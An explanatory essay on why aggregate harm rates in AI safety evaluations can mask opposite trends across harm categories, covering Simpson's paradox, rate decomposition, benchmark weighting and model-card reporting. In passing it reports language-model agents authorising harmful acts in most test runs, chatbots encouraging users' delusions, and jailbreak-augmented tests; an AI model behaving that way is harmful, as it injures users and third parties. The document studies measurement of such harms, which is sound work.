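# Why aggregate harm rates can hide opposite trends across harm categories

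## How harm rates are computed and how pooling can mislead

A harm rate is the share of a model's outputs that count as harmful. Developers and researchers use harm rates to compare generative AI models and to check whether a new release is safer than the last. For an image generator, a program that turns a written description into a picture, a content policy defines harm categories such as nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. An evaluation can report a rate for each category or one rate for all outputs together. The overall rate can fall while self-harm imagery becomes more common, or rise while the model improves in every category. Both can happen without any error in the data because of how averages work.

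### From prompts to a rate

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators with 10,000 prompts, which are the written requests given to a generator. Of these, 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that testers chose them because they were likely to draw out harmful output. The adversarial prompts covered nine harm categories, with 1,000 prompts in each. Each model produced an image for every prompt, and a judge labelled each image safe or unsafe. A judge can be a person, but this one was LlavaGuard, an AI model that checks images against a written policy. The harm rate is the share of images labelled unsafe.

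Friedrich and colleagues also write the rate as a probability, q = Pr[G(y) = 1]. This is the chance that the judge G flags an image y that the model generates from a prompt drawn at random from a distribution π. The rate depends on π and G as well as on the model, so changing the prompt list or the judge changes the same model's rate. Across four judges, the rate for one of these models ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

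Test lists vary in size and in how they categorize harm. *When Safety Collides* (2026) describes I2P, a list of 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activities. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) has 6,432 prompts in six main categories and 14 subcategories. Violence rates from different lists are therefore not directly comparable.

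Testers also have to decide how severe an output must be to count as harmful. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), human annotators scored each image for five kinds of harm on a scale of no, mild, moderate and extreme. Computing a harm rate means turning each score into a yes or a no, and a rate that counts mild cases will usually be higher than one that counts only extreme cases.

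Image generators are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless image on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) runs each I2P prompt ten times and computes two rates. The image-level rate is the share of all 47,030 images that the judge flags. The prompt-level rate is the share of prompts with at least one flagged image. The two rates can differ widely. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts 16 times each through one model, the judge flagged about 16% of the images, but 43% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image.

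A rate for a single category needs a stated denominator. Friedrich and colleagues give their category figures as shares of all images. For a model they trained only on images the judge had passed as safe, nudity accounts for 2.71% of images and self-harm for 0.23%, and the nine category figures add up to the overall rate of 16.6%. Nudity prompts made up a tenth of the list. If all the nude images came from those prompts, the same images would give a rate of 27.1% within the category, ten times the printed figure.

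Category figures also depend on whether the category describes the prompt or the image. In a sample of 609 unsafe images from a slightly earlier checkpoint of that model, 68, or about 11%, came from self-harm prompts. The judge classified only 1.4% of the unsafe images as self-harm, so it must have put most of those from self-harm prompts in other categories, such as violence. Pooled rates are easiest to calculate when categories describe prompts, because testers then know the size of each category before the model generates any images.

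### The pooled rate and its weights

The pooled rate is the share of all tested outputs that the judge labels harmful, whatever the category. Write rₖ for the rate in category k, and wₖ for the category weight, which in a pooled rate is the category's share of the test prompts. Then

R = Σ wₖrₖ

The weights add up to 1, so the pooled rate is a weighted average and lies between the lowest and highest category rates. The formula assumes that each output belongs to exactly one category, which is not true in some evaluations. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* allows several labels per prompt and counts an image under every label it carries, so its category figures cannot simply be weighted and summed to recover the overall figure.

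The results of Friedrich and colleagues show how much the weights can change the overall harm rate. The model trained on filtered pictures produced unsafe images for 1.2% of the safe prompts and 18.3% of the adversarial ones. Safe prompts had a weight of 0.1 and adversarial prompts 0.9, so the reported overall rate is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 18.3, or 16.6%. With nine safe prompts for every adversarial one, the same model's rate would be 2.9%. Friedrich and colleagues state that a test list this adversarial stress-tests a model and does not reflect typical use.

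A pooled harm rate always gives each category a weight. How to choose the weights is disputed, but if nobody chooses them, the number of prompts in each category sets them. For example, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tested language models on BBQ, a collection of multiple-choice questions about social bias. BBQ has 6,880 questions about race and ethnicity and 864 about sexual orientation, so a pooled score counts race and ethnicity about eight times as much as sexual orientation.

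### Opposite changes under fixed weights

The first problem is cancellation, in which opposite changes in different categories offset each other in the pooled rate. Suppose a test has equal numbers of nudity and hate prompts. The old release produces harmful images for 30% of the nudity prompts and 10% of the hate prompts, and the new release produces them for 20% of each. The pooled rate is 20% for both releases, so a reader who sees only that figure would conclude that nothing has changed, although the rate for hate prompts has doubled.

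Opposite changes cancel out in the pooled rate only when they change the number of harmful images by about the same amount. When one category has most of the prompts, a small change in its harm rate can outweigh a very large change in another category's rate, which can be called swamping. Suppose a list has 9,000 nudity prompts and 100 self-harm prompts. The harm rate for nudity falls from 20% to 18%, while the rate for self-harm rises from 5% to 25%. The total number of harmful images falls from 1,805 to 1,645 out of 9,100, so the pooled rate improves from 19.8% to 18.1%.

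The self-harm prompts have a weight of about 1.1%, so a rise of 20 percentage points in their harm rate adds only 0.2 points to the pooled rate. (A change from 10% to 12% is 2 percentage points.) Even if all 100 self-harm prompts had produced a harmful image, the pooled rate would still have fallen, to 18.9%.

A table in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) shows the same pattern in real data. The experiment tested versions of the language model Mistral-Large as agents in ten scenarios where they could authorise a harmful act. Each scenario had 240 runs, so each counted for one tenth of the pooled rate. The pooled rate of harmful authorisations rose from 78.2% in the version labelled Helpful to 82.9% in the version labelled SA, a modest rise of 4.7 points. But the rate rose by 29.2 points in a scenario about a contaminated lot and fell by 16.7 points in one about consumer data terms.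 It rose in five scenarios and fell in five, though several of the changes were about one point and could be chance.

### When every category moves the other way

The pooled rate can also move in the opposite direction from the rate in every category. This can happen when the mix of prompts changes between releases, such as when release A is tested on 900 nudity prompts and 100 hate prompts, and release B is tested on 100 nudity prompts and 900 hate prompts.

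| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 10% of 900 = 90 | 8% of 100 = 8 |
| Hate | 40% of 100 = 40 | 35% of 900 = 315 |
| Pooled | 130 of 1,000 = 13.0% | 323 of 1,000 = 32.3% |

Release B has a lower harm rate than release A on both nudity and hate prompts, but its pooled rate is two and a half times as high. This happens because hate prompts in this example produce harmful images far more often than nudity prompts do, and release B was tested on many more hate prompts. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, or Simpson's reversal.

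A smaller shift in prompts can also mislead. If 56% of release A's prompts and 44% of release B's had been about nudity, with the rest about hate, the pooled rates would have been 23.2% and 23.1%. That 12-point shift would have almost completely hidden the improvements in both categories.

Karl Pearson pointed out the phenomenon in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023, *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*). Edward Simpson's paper followed in 1951, and Colin Blyth named the paradox after him in 1972. Simpson's own example used invented patients, as Nickerson and Brown (2019) explain in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*. Overall, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died. Among men, however, 38% of the treated died against 43% of the untreated, and among women 56% against 60%. Treatment helped both sexes, but in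 the total the benefit disappeared rather than reversed.

The best-known real case of a full reversal comes from medicine. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients, or 78%. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes stones through a small puncture in the skin, succeeded in 289 of 350, or 83%. The order reverses when patients are separated by stone size.

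| | Open surgery | Percutaneous nephrolithotomy |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the percutaneous method for both small and large stones. Three quarters of the open operations were on large stones, which are harder to treat, while about three quarters of the percutaneous ones were on small stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* recalculates the success rates with the same mix of stone sizes for both treatments. With the combined mix of all 700 patients, the rates are 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for the percutaneous method.

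The pooled harm rate can also change when the model and its category rates stay the same. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists this as Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the whole dataset but not in any of its parts. For example, if release A receives release B's prompts and its category rates stay at 10% and 40%, its pooled rate rises from 13.0% to 37.0%.

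### What fixed weights guarantee

A reversal cannot happen while the weights stay the same. With fixed weights the change in the pooled rate is

ΔR = Σ wₖΔrₖ

where Δ stands for the new value minus the old. If every category rate falls, every term with a positive weight is negative, and the sum has to be negative as well. The change in the pooled rate is then itself a weighted average of the category changes, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. This gives a quick check on published figures. In the example of releases A and B, the category rates changed by −2 and −5 points and the pooled rate by +19.3. A number so far outside the range means that the mix moved.

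Fixed weights don't prevent cancellation or swamping, since the weights were constant in both examples. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, distinguish these cases from the paradox. They list the 27 ways that two subgroups and their total can each go up, go down or stay level. Only four count as Simpson's paradox under their definition, which requires both subgroups to go up or both to go down, and the total to do something else. Another six resemble the paradox but don't qualify, because their subgroups go in opposite directions. Evaluators who run one prompt list on every release hold the weights constant, so most of the hidden trends in safety reports belong with these six.

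Paraschou and colleagues, for example, trained three language models to be less biased about gender and tested them on other attributes before and after. Half of the BBQ questions for each attribute are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", and half contain enough information for a definite answer. Accuracy on questions about physical appearance rose overall in all three models but fell on the ambiguous half in all three. Paraschou and colleagues connect this with Simpson's paradox, but each half had the same weight before and after the training, so overall accuracy rose because the gain on the clear half was larger than the loss on the ambiguous half. The averages for one model, Mistral 7B, fit the fixed-weight formula. Accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the clear questions, by 2.8 on the ambiguous ones and by 14.5 on all of them, which is almost exactly the midpoint.

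Even if the number of prompts in each harm category stays fixed, pooling can mislead when the mix of prompts within a category changes. Fenton, Neil and Constantinou (2015), in *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials*, construct a drug trial with 200 patients in each combination of sex and treatment. Patients who take the drug recover at a higher rate overall, among men and among women. When the same patients are also divided by age, those who take the drug recover at a lower rate in all four groups. The drug looked better before that split because 320 of the 400 people who took it were young, and the young recover more easily. Similarly, two prompt lists might each have 1,000 hate prompts, with blunt requests in one and mostly coded requests in the other. If each release of a model were tested on a different list, the harm rate for hate could rise even though the model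 had improved on both kinds of request. Running identical prompts on both releases prevents this, because every subgroup of prompts then has the same weight for both.

Identical prompts also protect against deliberate manipulation. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)* (Percus and Percus, 2018) shows that someone with a finished comparison can always divide the data into two parts that both contradict the overall result, although the contradiction may not be statistically significant. This requires dividing the two sides of the comparison in different proportions, which is impossible when testers assign categories to shared prompts in advance but still somewhat possible when a judge assigns categories to finished images.

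### Splitting a change into its parts

When the weights have changed, the effect of the mix can be separated exactly from the effect of the model. The method comes from demography, where Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955. One country can have a higher death rate than another because people of each age die more often there, or because its population is older, and Kitagawa's formula says how much of the gap is due to each. For harm rates it reads

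ΔR = Σ w̄ₖΔrₖ + Σ r̄ₖΔwₖ

where the bar marks the average of the old value and the new one. The first sum is the part due to changed category rates, and the second is the part due to the changed mix. To see that nothing is missing, take one category with old values w and r and new values w′ and r′. The two terms are ½(w + w′)(r′ − r) and ½(r + r′)(w′ − w). Multiplied out and added together they leave w′r′ − wr, which is exactly that category's contribution to the change in the pooled rate.

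Applied to the invented examples, the formula gives these contributions in percentage points:

| Example | Category | From changed rates | From changed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Nudity | −5.0 | 0 |
| | Hate | +5.0 | 0 |
| Swamping | Nudity | −1.98 | 0 |
| | Self-harm | +0.22 | 0 |
| Releases A and B | Nudity | −1.0 | −7.2 |
| | Hate | −2.5 | +30.0 |

The aggregate harm rate rose 19.3 points from release A to release B. The model improved, which lowered the rate by 3.5 points, but the changed category mix made the test much harder and raised it by 22.8. In the cancellation example, the rate contributions sum to zero, so the split is of little use unless the evaluation reports it for each category.

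Kitagawa's formula uses averages to avoid an arbitrary choice between the two releases' weights. The improvement from changed rates would be 2.3 points with release A's weights and 4.7 with release B's, and the formula gives the midpoint, 3.5. In the kidney stone data, the same calculation shows that percutaneous surgery lost 5.4 points from its lower success rates within each stone size and gained 9.9 from having easier patients, for a net lead of 4.6 points (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

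With two categories, the mix effect equals the shift in weight multiplied by the gap between the categories' average rates. For releases A and B, this is 0.8 × 28.5 = 22.8 points. If hate and nudity prompts had been equally likely to draw out harmful images, no change in the mix could have moved the pooled rate. A high rate in one category is therefore not enough to explain a change. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual that extends the method to any number of factors and populations, makes the same point about poverty. Race may be strongly related to poverty in a given year, but a change in racial composition may still explain very little of the change in the poverty rate between two years.

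### Which figure answers the question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, argues that we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the category rates or the pooled rate is right. As Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay summarise his position, the correct answer may lie in the combined data, the separated data or neither. It depends on the causal structure, that is, which things influence which.

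Stone size comes before the choice of operation and affects both that choice and the outcome, so a fair comparison of operations has to hold it constant. Likewise, when testers write the prompt list, a fair comparison of releases has to hold the mix of prompts constant. The new release did not cause the extra hate prompts, so they should not count against it.

With user traffic, however, a release can itself change the mix of requests. For example, a new release might draw pictures with legible text for the first time and attract people who make hateful memes. The pooled rate on real traffic is then the right measure of how the release changed the share of harmful images in circulation, because holding the mix constant would remove part of the effect. Category rates are still needed to tell whether the model handles a given request more safely. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay make the general point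 in reply to Pearl that the same data in the same context can support either reading, depending on the question.

A lot of money can depend on whether results are pooled. Percus and Percus mention a drug, Xinlay, that had failed to beat a placebo in each of two clinical trials. Its manufacturer proposed pooling the trials, which would have put the drug ahead of the placebo, but the regulator's panel refused.

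### Where weights change unnoticed

The category mix changes most visibly when developers replace the prompt list. They do this when models have learned to handle the old prompts or when a policy adds a category. The new list usually has different proportions of each category, so the first harm rate measured on it isn't comparable with earlier rates, even if it is reported under the same name. Developers can restore the comparison by also running the old model release on the new list.

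Selecting prompts by their effect on a model also changes the category weights, though less visibly. According to *InGuard* (2026), the test set Six-CD keeps a prompt only if it produces unsafe images in at least four of five generations. If the model used for selection seldom draws a category well enough for the judge to flag it, that category would lose most of its prompts and therefore most of its weight. The weights stay fixed as long as the prompt list does, but each model gets its own mix of categories if testers repeat the selection for every new model or search for adversarial prompts against each model separately.

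If testers leave blocked outputs out of the denominator, the pooled harm rate can rise even when a filter prevents harm. For example, if 1,000 nudity prompts have a harm rate of 10% and 1,000 hate prompts have a rate of 40%, the pooled rate is 25%. Suppose a developer then adds a filter that refuses 800 of the nudity prompts, and the harm rates for the remaining prompts stay the same. The filter prevents 80 harmful images, leaving 20 from the nudity prompts and 400 from the hate prompts. The pooled rate rises to 35% if testers count only the 1,200 remaining images, but falls to 21% if they also count each refusal as a safe outcome.

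Testers can avoid the problem by switching the filters off. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) does this for the seven models it compares, generating ten images per prompt with each model from the same 1,184 prompts. The results describe the underlying models without the protection that users of the finished products would have.

Failed outputs cause the same problem in tests of language models. Before the gender training, Mistral 7B often answered BBQ questions in the wrong format. With the training, its share of valid answers on physical appearance rose by 10.4 points for the clear questions and by 4.0 points for the ambiguous ones. Paraschou and colleagues divided by all questions, so the weight of each question type stayed the same. If they had divided by valid answers only, the clear questions, on which the models had improved, would have gained weight.

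Pooled rates from live traffic have no fixed category weights, because the mix of user requests changes daily. If a filter frustrates people who want nude images, they may go elsewhere, and other categories will then make up a larger share of the remaining requests. A news event can multiply violent requests within hours. Unless the company publishes the number of requests in each category for both periods, outsiders cannot tell whether a change in the pooled rate came from the model or from the users.

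## The case for one overall score

Someone deciding whether to release or buy a model has to weigh harms against each other. If a new image generator draws less nudity but more hate imagery than the old one, choosing either means accepting more of one harm to get less of the other. An overall score settles that trade-off with the same formula for every model. Stanford University, Google and the industry consortium MLCommons all publish combined safety results for language models, but they calculate them differently.

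### How three publishers calculate their results

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public leaderboard that combines five existing benchmarks. Three of them, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team, consist of requests that a model should not fulfil. XSTest mixes such requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a stuck computer process. The fifth is BBQ, the set of questions about social bias. BBQ is scored by accuracy, and the other four by the average rating from two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the five results on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest.

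Each benchmark therefore has a weight of one fifth, whatever its size. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists 100 prompts in the leaderboard's data, and its *Anthropic Red Team* lists 995, so one response to a SimpleSafetyTests prompt counts about ten times as much as one to an Anthropic Red Team prompt. The harm categories have no stated weights. Violence appears in four of the five benchmarks and sexual content in two. The score also covers more than harmful output, because a model loses points on XSTest for refusing harmless requests.

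MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark gives each system an overall grade instead of a score. It has over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports. The grade depends on how often a system's responses violate the benchmark's rules, compared with a reference system. A system is Poor if its violation rate is more than three times the reference rate, Fair if 1.5 to 3 times, Good if between half and 1.5 times, and Very Good if less than half. Excellent requires violations in under 0.1% of responses. The grades cover wide ranges, so if the reference rate were 4%, a system could go from 2.1% to 5.9% and still be Good.

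Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card (a short public document about a model) from September, reports only how violation rates changed from the model's predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate fell by 0.4 percentage points on an automated test of Google's content policies for text, did not change for images given to the model, and rose by 5.4 points across multiple languages. Google summarized the two models as performing similarly on safety, with a slight regression in languages other than English.

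Readers cannot tell whether "slight" is fair without the underlying rates. A rise of 5.4 points from 1% would make the rate more than six times as high, while the same rise from 40% would be modest. Google DeepMind adds that its staff reviewed the losses and found nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, had already noted the lack of absolute numbers for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

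Each Gemini figure pools several content policies, but even the few figures Google publishes have moved in different directions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the text rate fell by 3.1 points and the image rate by 2.3, while the multilingual rate rose by 0.1. In its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the image rate fell by 0.33 points and the multilingual rate rose by 0.11. These two small rises could be chance, but readers would not have seen the 5.4-point rise for Gemini 3.8 Flash if Google had published only the text figure.

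### A release or purchase needs one decision

When MLCommons launched AILuminate, its president, Peter Mattson, said companies are building AI into their products but "have no standardized way of evaluating product safety", insideHPC reported. He compared AI models to cars and planes, which also need industry-standard tests. Few buyers have the time or expertise to weigh twelve hazard rates for each of 20 models. Without a formula, they will still weigh the harms, but probably less consistently and without telling anyone how. If the formula is published, others can at least criticise the weights.

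A decision requires a rule, which can have several conditions, so this argument is wrong to assume that one decision requires one number. Google's release process uses a separate condition for at least one harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash had to meet separate launch thresholds for child safety, whatever its average on other policies.

The argument also assumes that different buyers should use the same weights. The maker of a children's drawing app and the maker of a tool for news illustrators would reasonably disagree about how much nudity and violence matter. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), which covers the MLCommons forerunner of AILuminate, describes a grading system that users could adjust for a range of use cases. An overall score is most useful as a first filter, or to a buyer whose needs resemble the ones its designers had in mind.

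### Pooling gives more statistical power

Small categories produce noisy rates. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial language models in ten domains, such as misinformation, self-harm and privacy. Aymara AI, the product that the study introduces, wrote 25 adversarial prompts for each domain from a written policy and judged every response as safe or unsafe. Contreras discarded 24 prompts on which the judge had applied the policy inconsistently, which left 20 to 25 per domain and 226 in total. One different response changes a model's score by 4.5 points in a domain with 22 prompts, but by 0.4 points in a pooled score over all 226.

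Testing each category separately also produces more false alarms. If nothing has changed and an evaluator checks ten independent categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, compared with 5% for a single pooled test.

But pooling only helps to detect a change if the categories move in the same direction. Suppose there are ten categories of equal size with equally noisy rates. Pooling them cuts the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If the harm rate rises by 5 points in every category, so does the pooled rate, and the change is 3.2 times as easy to detect as in a single category. If the rate rises by 5 points in only one category, the pooled rate rises by just 0.5 points. Because the noise falls only 3.2-fold, the change is then 3.2 times as hard to detect as in that category alone. When opposite changes cancel exactly, the pooled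 rate stays the same, so testing more prompts can't reveal them.

### What an average says about 20 models

Contreras tested the 20 models between May 21 and June 9, 2025. The mean safety score was 73.2%, which is the share of responses judged safe, averaged over models and domains. Domain averages ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. No provider was best in every domain.

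| Rank by average | Model | Average | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% | 45.5% |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 31.8% |
| 4 | GPT 4.1 | 85.5% | 31.8% |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 40.9% |
| 13 | Grok 3 | 68.7% | 40.9% |
| 20 | Command R | 52.4% | 8.7% |

The overall ranking hides differences between domains. Grok 3 came 13th, but its lowest domain score was higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1. First place also depends on a single domain, because Claude Sonnet 4 would lead Claude Haiku 3.5 by 92.0% to 90.7% if each model's lowest domain score were excluded.

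Contreras also tested whether the differences between models could be due to chance. An analysis of variance, which compares the spread between the models' averages with the spread of scores within each model, found a significant difference somewhere among the 20 models (F = 1.68, p = 0.04). A follow-up test, corrected for the 190 possible pairs, found no significant difference between any two models, even though the highest and lowest averages were 34 points apart. Contreras attributes this to the small sample of ten domain scores per model and expects a larger evaluation to detect real differences.

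Most of the spread within each model's scores comes from the domains, since nearly every model did well on misinformation and badly on privacy. The significance test counted this shared difficulty as noise, although all 20 models answered the same prompts and the published statistics are enough to separate it out. Differences between domains account for about 64% of the variation in the 200 scores, differences between models for about 15%, and a mixture of chance and individual strengths and weaknesses for the remaining 21%. Removing the domain differences raises F from 1.68 to about 6.4 and reduces the gap needed to tell two models apart from about 41 points to about 21.

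By that calculation, the best model differs reliably from roughly the bottom six, but still not from the rest. The top six are within 3.1 points of one another. The average can therefore separate strong models from weak ones in this study, but it cannot support an exact ranking. It is also a poor guide to a model's score in a particular domain, which depends much more on the domain than on the model. Testing whether a general tendency towards safety lies behind such averages requires correlations between categories.

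### A fixed measure leaves less to choose from

A developer with ten category rates can advertise whichever one improved. Suppose a new release is no safer than the old one, and each rate is equally likely to move up or down by chance, independently of the others. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten will appear to improve. A developer that has to publish a single overall score, whatever the result, can't pick a favorable rate in this way.

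Kaiyom and colleagues had a similar concern about the choice of benchmarks, writing that developers who report safety results generally use a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests. They cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. HELM Safety runs the same five benchmarks on every model.

The protection comes from fixing the measure before anyone sees the results. Fixing a complete table of category rates in advance would work equally well, as long as developers had to publish every row. A single score gives little protection if its publisher can choose the formula or the prompts afterwards. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that the same label often covers different measurements. One "safety score" rewards a model for not leaking forbidden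 information, another weights several aspects of personalised safety equally, and a third is a weighted score for medical safety. Some combined scores weight all parts equally, and others weight them by domain or difficulty.

The choice of prompts can change a ranking even within one benchmark. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench twice, the second time with text added to the prompts to break down the models' refusals. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain prompts (0.898 to 0.849) but lower with the added text (0.602 to 0.765), and a company could honestly publish either result as its HarmBench score.

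Fixed measures also become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS marks SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team as saturated, meaning that many models score too near the top for the test to distinguish them well. Such a benchmark keeps its one-fifth weight in the HELM Safety average but has little influence on the ranking. Publishers can update the prompts, but Google DeepMind, which does so, warns that the new figures are not directly comparable with those in previous model cards.

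### The pooled rate as expected harm

The most ambitious argument is that a pooled rate can estimate how much harm a model will do. Let pₖ be the share of real requests that fall in category k, hₖ the share of those requests that produce a harmful output, and sₖ the average damage that one such output causes. The expected harm per request is

H = Σ pₖhₖsₖ

If the test has the same mix of categories as real use, pₖ equals the weight wₖ. If the test prompts are also typical of real requests within each category, hₖ equals the measured rate rₖ. If all harmful outputs are equally severe, sₖ is the same number s in every category. The formula then becomes H = sR, where R is the pooled rate. Halving the pooled rate would halve the expected harm, and a small rise in one category's rate would be outweighed by a large fall in the rate of another category of the same size.

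Adversarial tests don't meet the first two conditions. Dangerous requests are far more common in them than in ordinary use, and testers choose the requests most likely to succeed. All the prompts in Contreras's study were adversarial, so its 73.2% doesn't mean that an ordinary user has a 27% chance of an unsafe reply. A random sample of requests to one product would meet both conditions for that product, at least until its users changed.

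Some harms would be graver than others even if the sample of requests were perfect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates, treating the observed frequencies as reliable probabilities and ignoring severity. It also warns that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Contreras's average gives copyright violations the same one-tenth weight as the abuse of children and animals. A model that refused more requests for song lyrics could keep the same average while helping more often with abuse.

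## The case for a separate result in each category

Copyright violations and the abuse of children have different victims, so a model that improves on one does nothing for the victims of the other. Similarly, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions harms that user, while one that writes racist abuse mostly harms people outside the conversation. If one kind of harm falls while another rises, the average can stay the same even though one group is worse off.

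Harms also have different causes. An image generator may produce too much nudity because of the pictures in its training data, and hateful memes because it fails to recognize the meaning of a coded phrase. To fix either problem, a developer has to know which one the generator has.

Deciding whether a gain in one harm category justifies a loss in another means weighing some people's interests against others', and outsiders can't check that judgement unless they see both results. This is a reason to publish each category's result, and it is compatible with using a formula to make the final decision. A table of category results also lets readers calculate an average with any weights they like, and they couldn't reconstruct the table from an average alone. The stricter claim that no gain can compensate for a loss goes too far, because it would rule out a release that halved the number of replies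 encouraging suicide but added one gory description per million conversations, a trade almost everyone would accept.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI publishes a system card, a longer form of model card, with each major release. These cards are a good test of the argument because they usually give a score for each harm category alongside a sentence or two summarizing the results. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers quickly, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering.

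The category scores come from the Production Benchmarks, a test set that OpenAI built from difficult conversations in real use. It concentrated on cases that its existing models handled poorly, because those models were already scoring close to the maximum on its older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the conversations are typically very long and that the earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. The score is the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's content policy, so a score of 90% means a category rate of 10%.

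OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic. The scores are better suited to comparing two models in the same table.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3% | 99.5% | +11.2 |
| Self-harm | 92.5% | 93.8% | +1.3 |
| Extremism | 98.9% | 100.0% | +1.1 |
| Sexual content | 91.7% | 92.7% | +1.0 |
| Violence | 93.8% | 94.6% | +0.8 |
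| Personal data | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 93.8% | −0.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 95.7% | 93.5% | −2.2 |
| Illicit behaviour | 85.3% | 82.7% | −2.6 |
| Harassment | 83.6% | 77.0% | −6.6 |
| Hate | 89.7% | 80.2% | −9.5 |
| Unweighted mean | 92.2% | 91.6% | −0.6 |

OpenAI's table doesn't report a mean, but the mean safety score across its eleven categories barely changed, even though five categories improved and five got worse. The share of unsafe replies almost doubled in the hate conversations, from 10.3% to 19.8%. It fell from 11.7% to 0.5% in the mental health conversations, where users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The mean safety score of the ten categories other than mental health fell by 1.7 points.

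OpenAI wrote that the two GPT-5.2 models "generally perform on par with or better than" their predecessors. This is true of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which didn't get worse in any of the eleven categories and whose mean rose from 86.9% to 94.5%. But GPT-5.2 Instant got worse on hate and harassment, which the summary does not mention. Describing both models in one sentence hides Instant's declines behind Thinking's gains, much as an average across categories can hide a decline in one of them. The summary also credits both models with a particular improvement on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, although Instant's score fell by 0.7 points. That drop may be noise, since OpenAI notes that scores vary somewhat from run to run.

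The results for the release before that were even more lopsided. OpenAI scored GPT-5.1 Thinking and its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking, in 13 categories. Ten scores fell, including harassment by 6.8 points, sexual content involving minors by 5.2 and hate by 4.4. Extremism stayed at 100%, and personal data rose by 3.4 points. The mean fell only from 88.5% to 88.3%, because the mental health score rose by 21.8 points, from 46.6% to 68.4%. OpenAI called overall safety performance comparable but noted light regressions in harassment, hate and sexual content.

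### Finding the fault and fixing it

A developer needs to know which harm increased because different harms call for different remedies. When testing showed that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text, OpenAI relied on safeguards in ChatGPT that work outside the model and on extra restrictions for users it knows to be minors. For sensitive conversations about mental health, OpenAI mentions sending the user to a specific safer model, but neither this nor the measures for sexual text would do much about hateful jokes.

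In one of the GPT-5.2 tests, OpenAI combined requests from several harm categories with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and reported a single score for all of them. The score fell from 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 87.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI then examined the failures and attributed some to errors by the automatic grader and the rest to what appeared to be a regression in illicit behaviour. The combined score revealed that there was a problem, but OpenAI could not tell from it what to investigate.

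It is harder to show that publishing category results leads to repairs. In November 2025, OpenAI promised further work on the three regressions it had named for GPT-5.1 Thinking. A month later, it reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had gained 11.0 points on harassment, 9.9 on hate and 1.3 on sexual content. However, the new model also improved in seven of the other eight categories, so the gains may have had little to do with the promise. OpenAI can also see its category results without publishing them.

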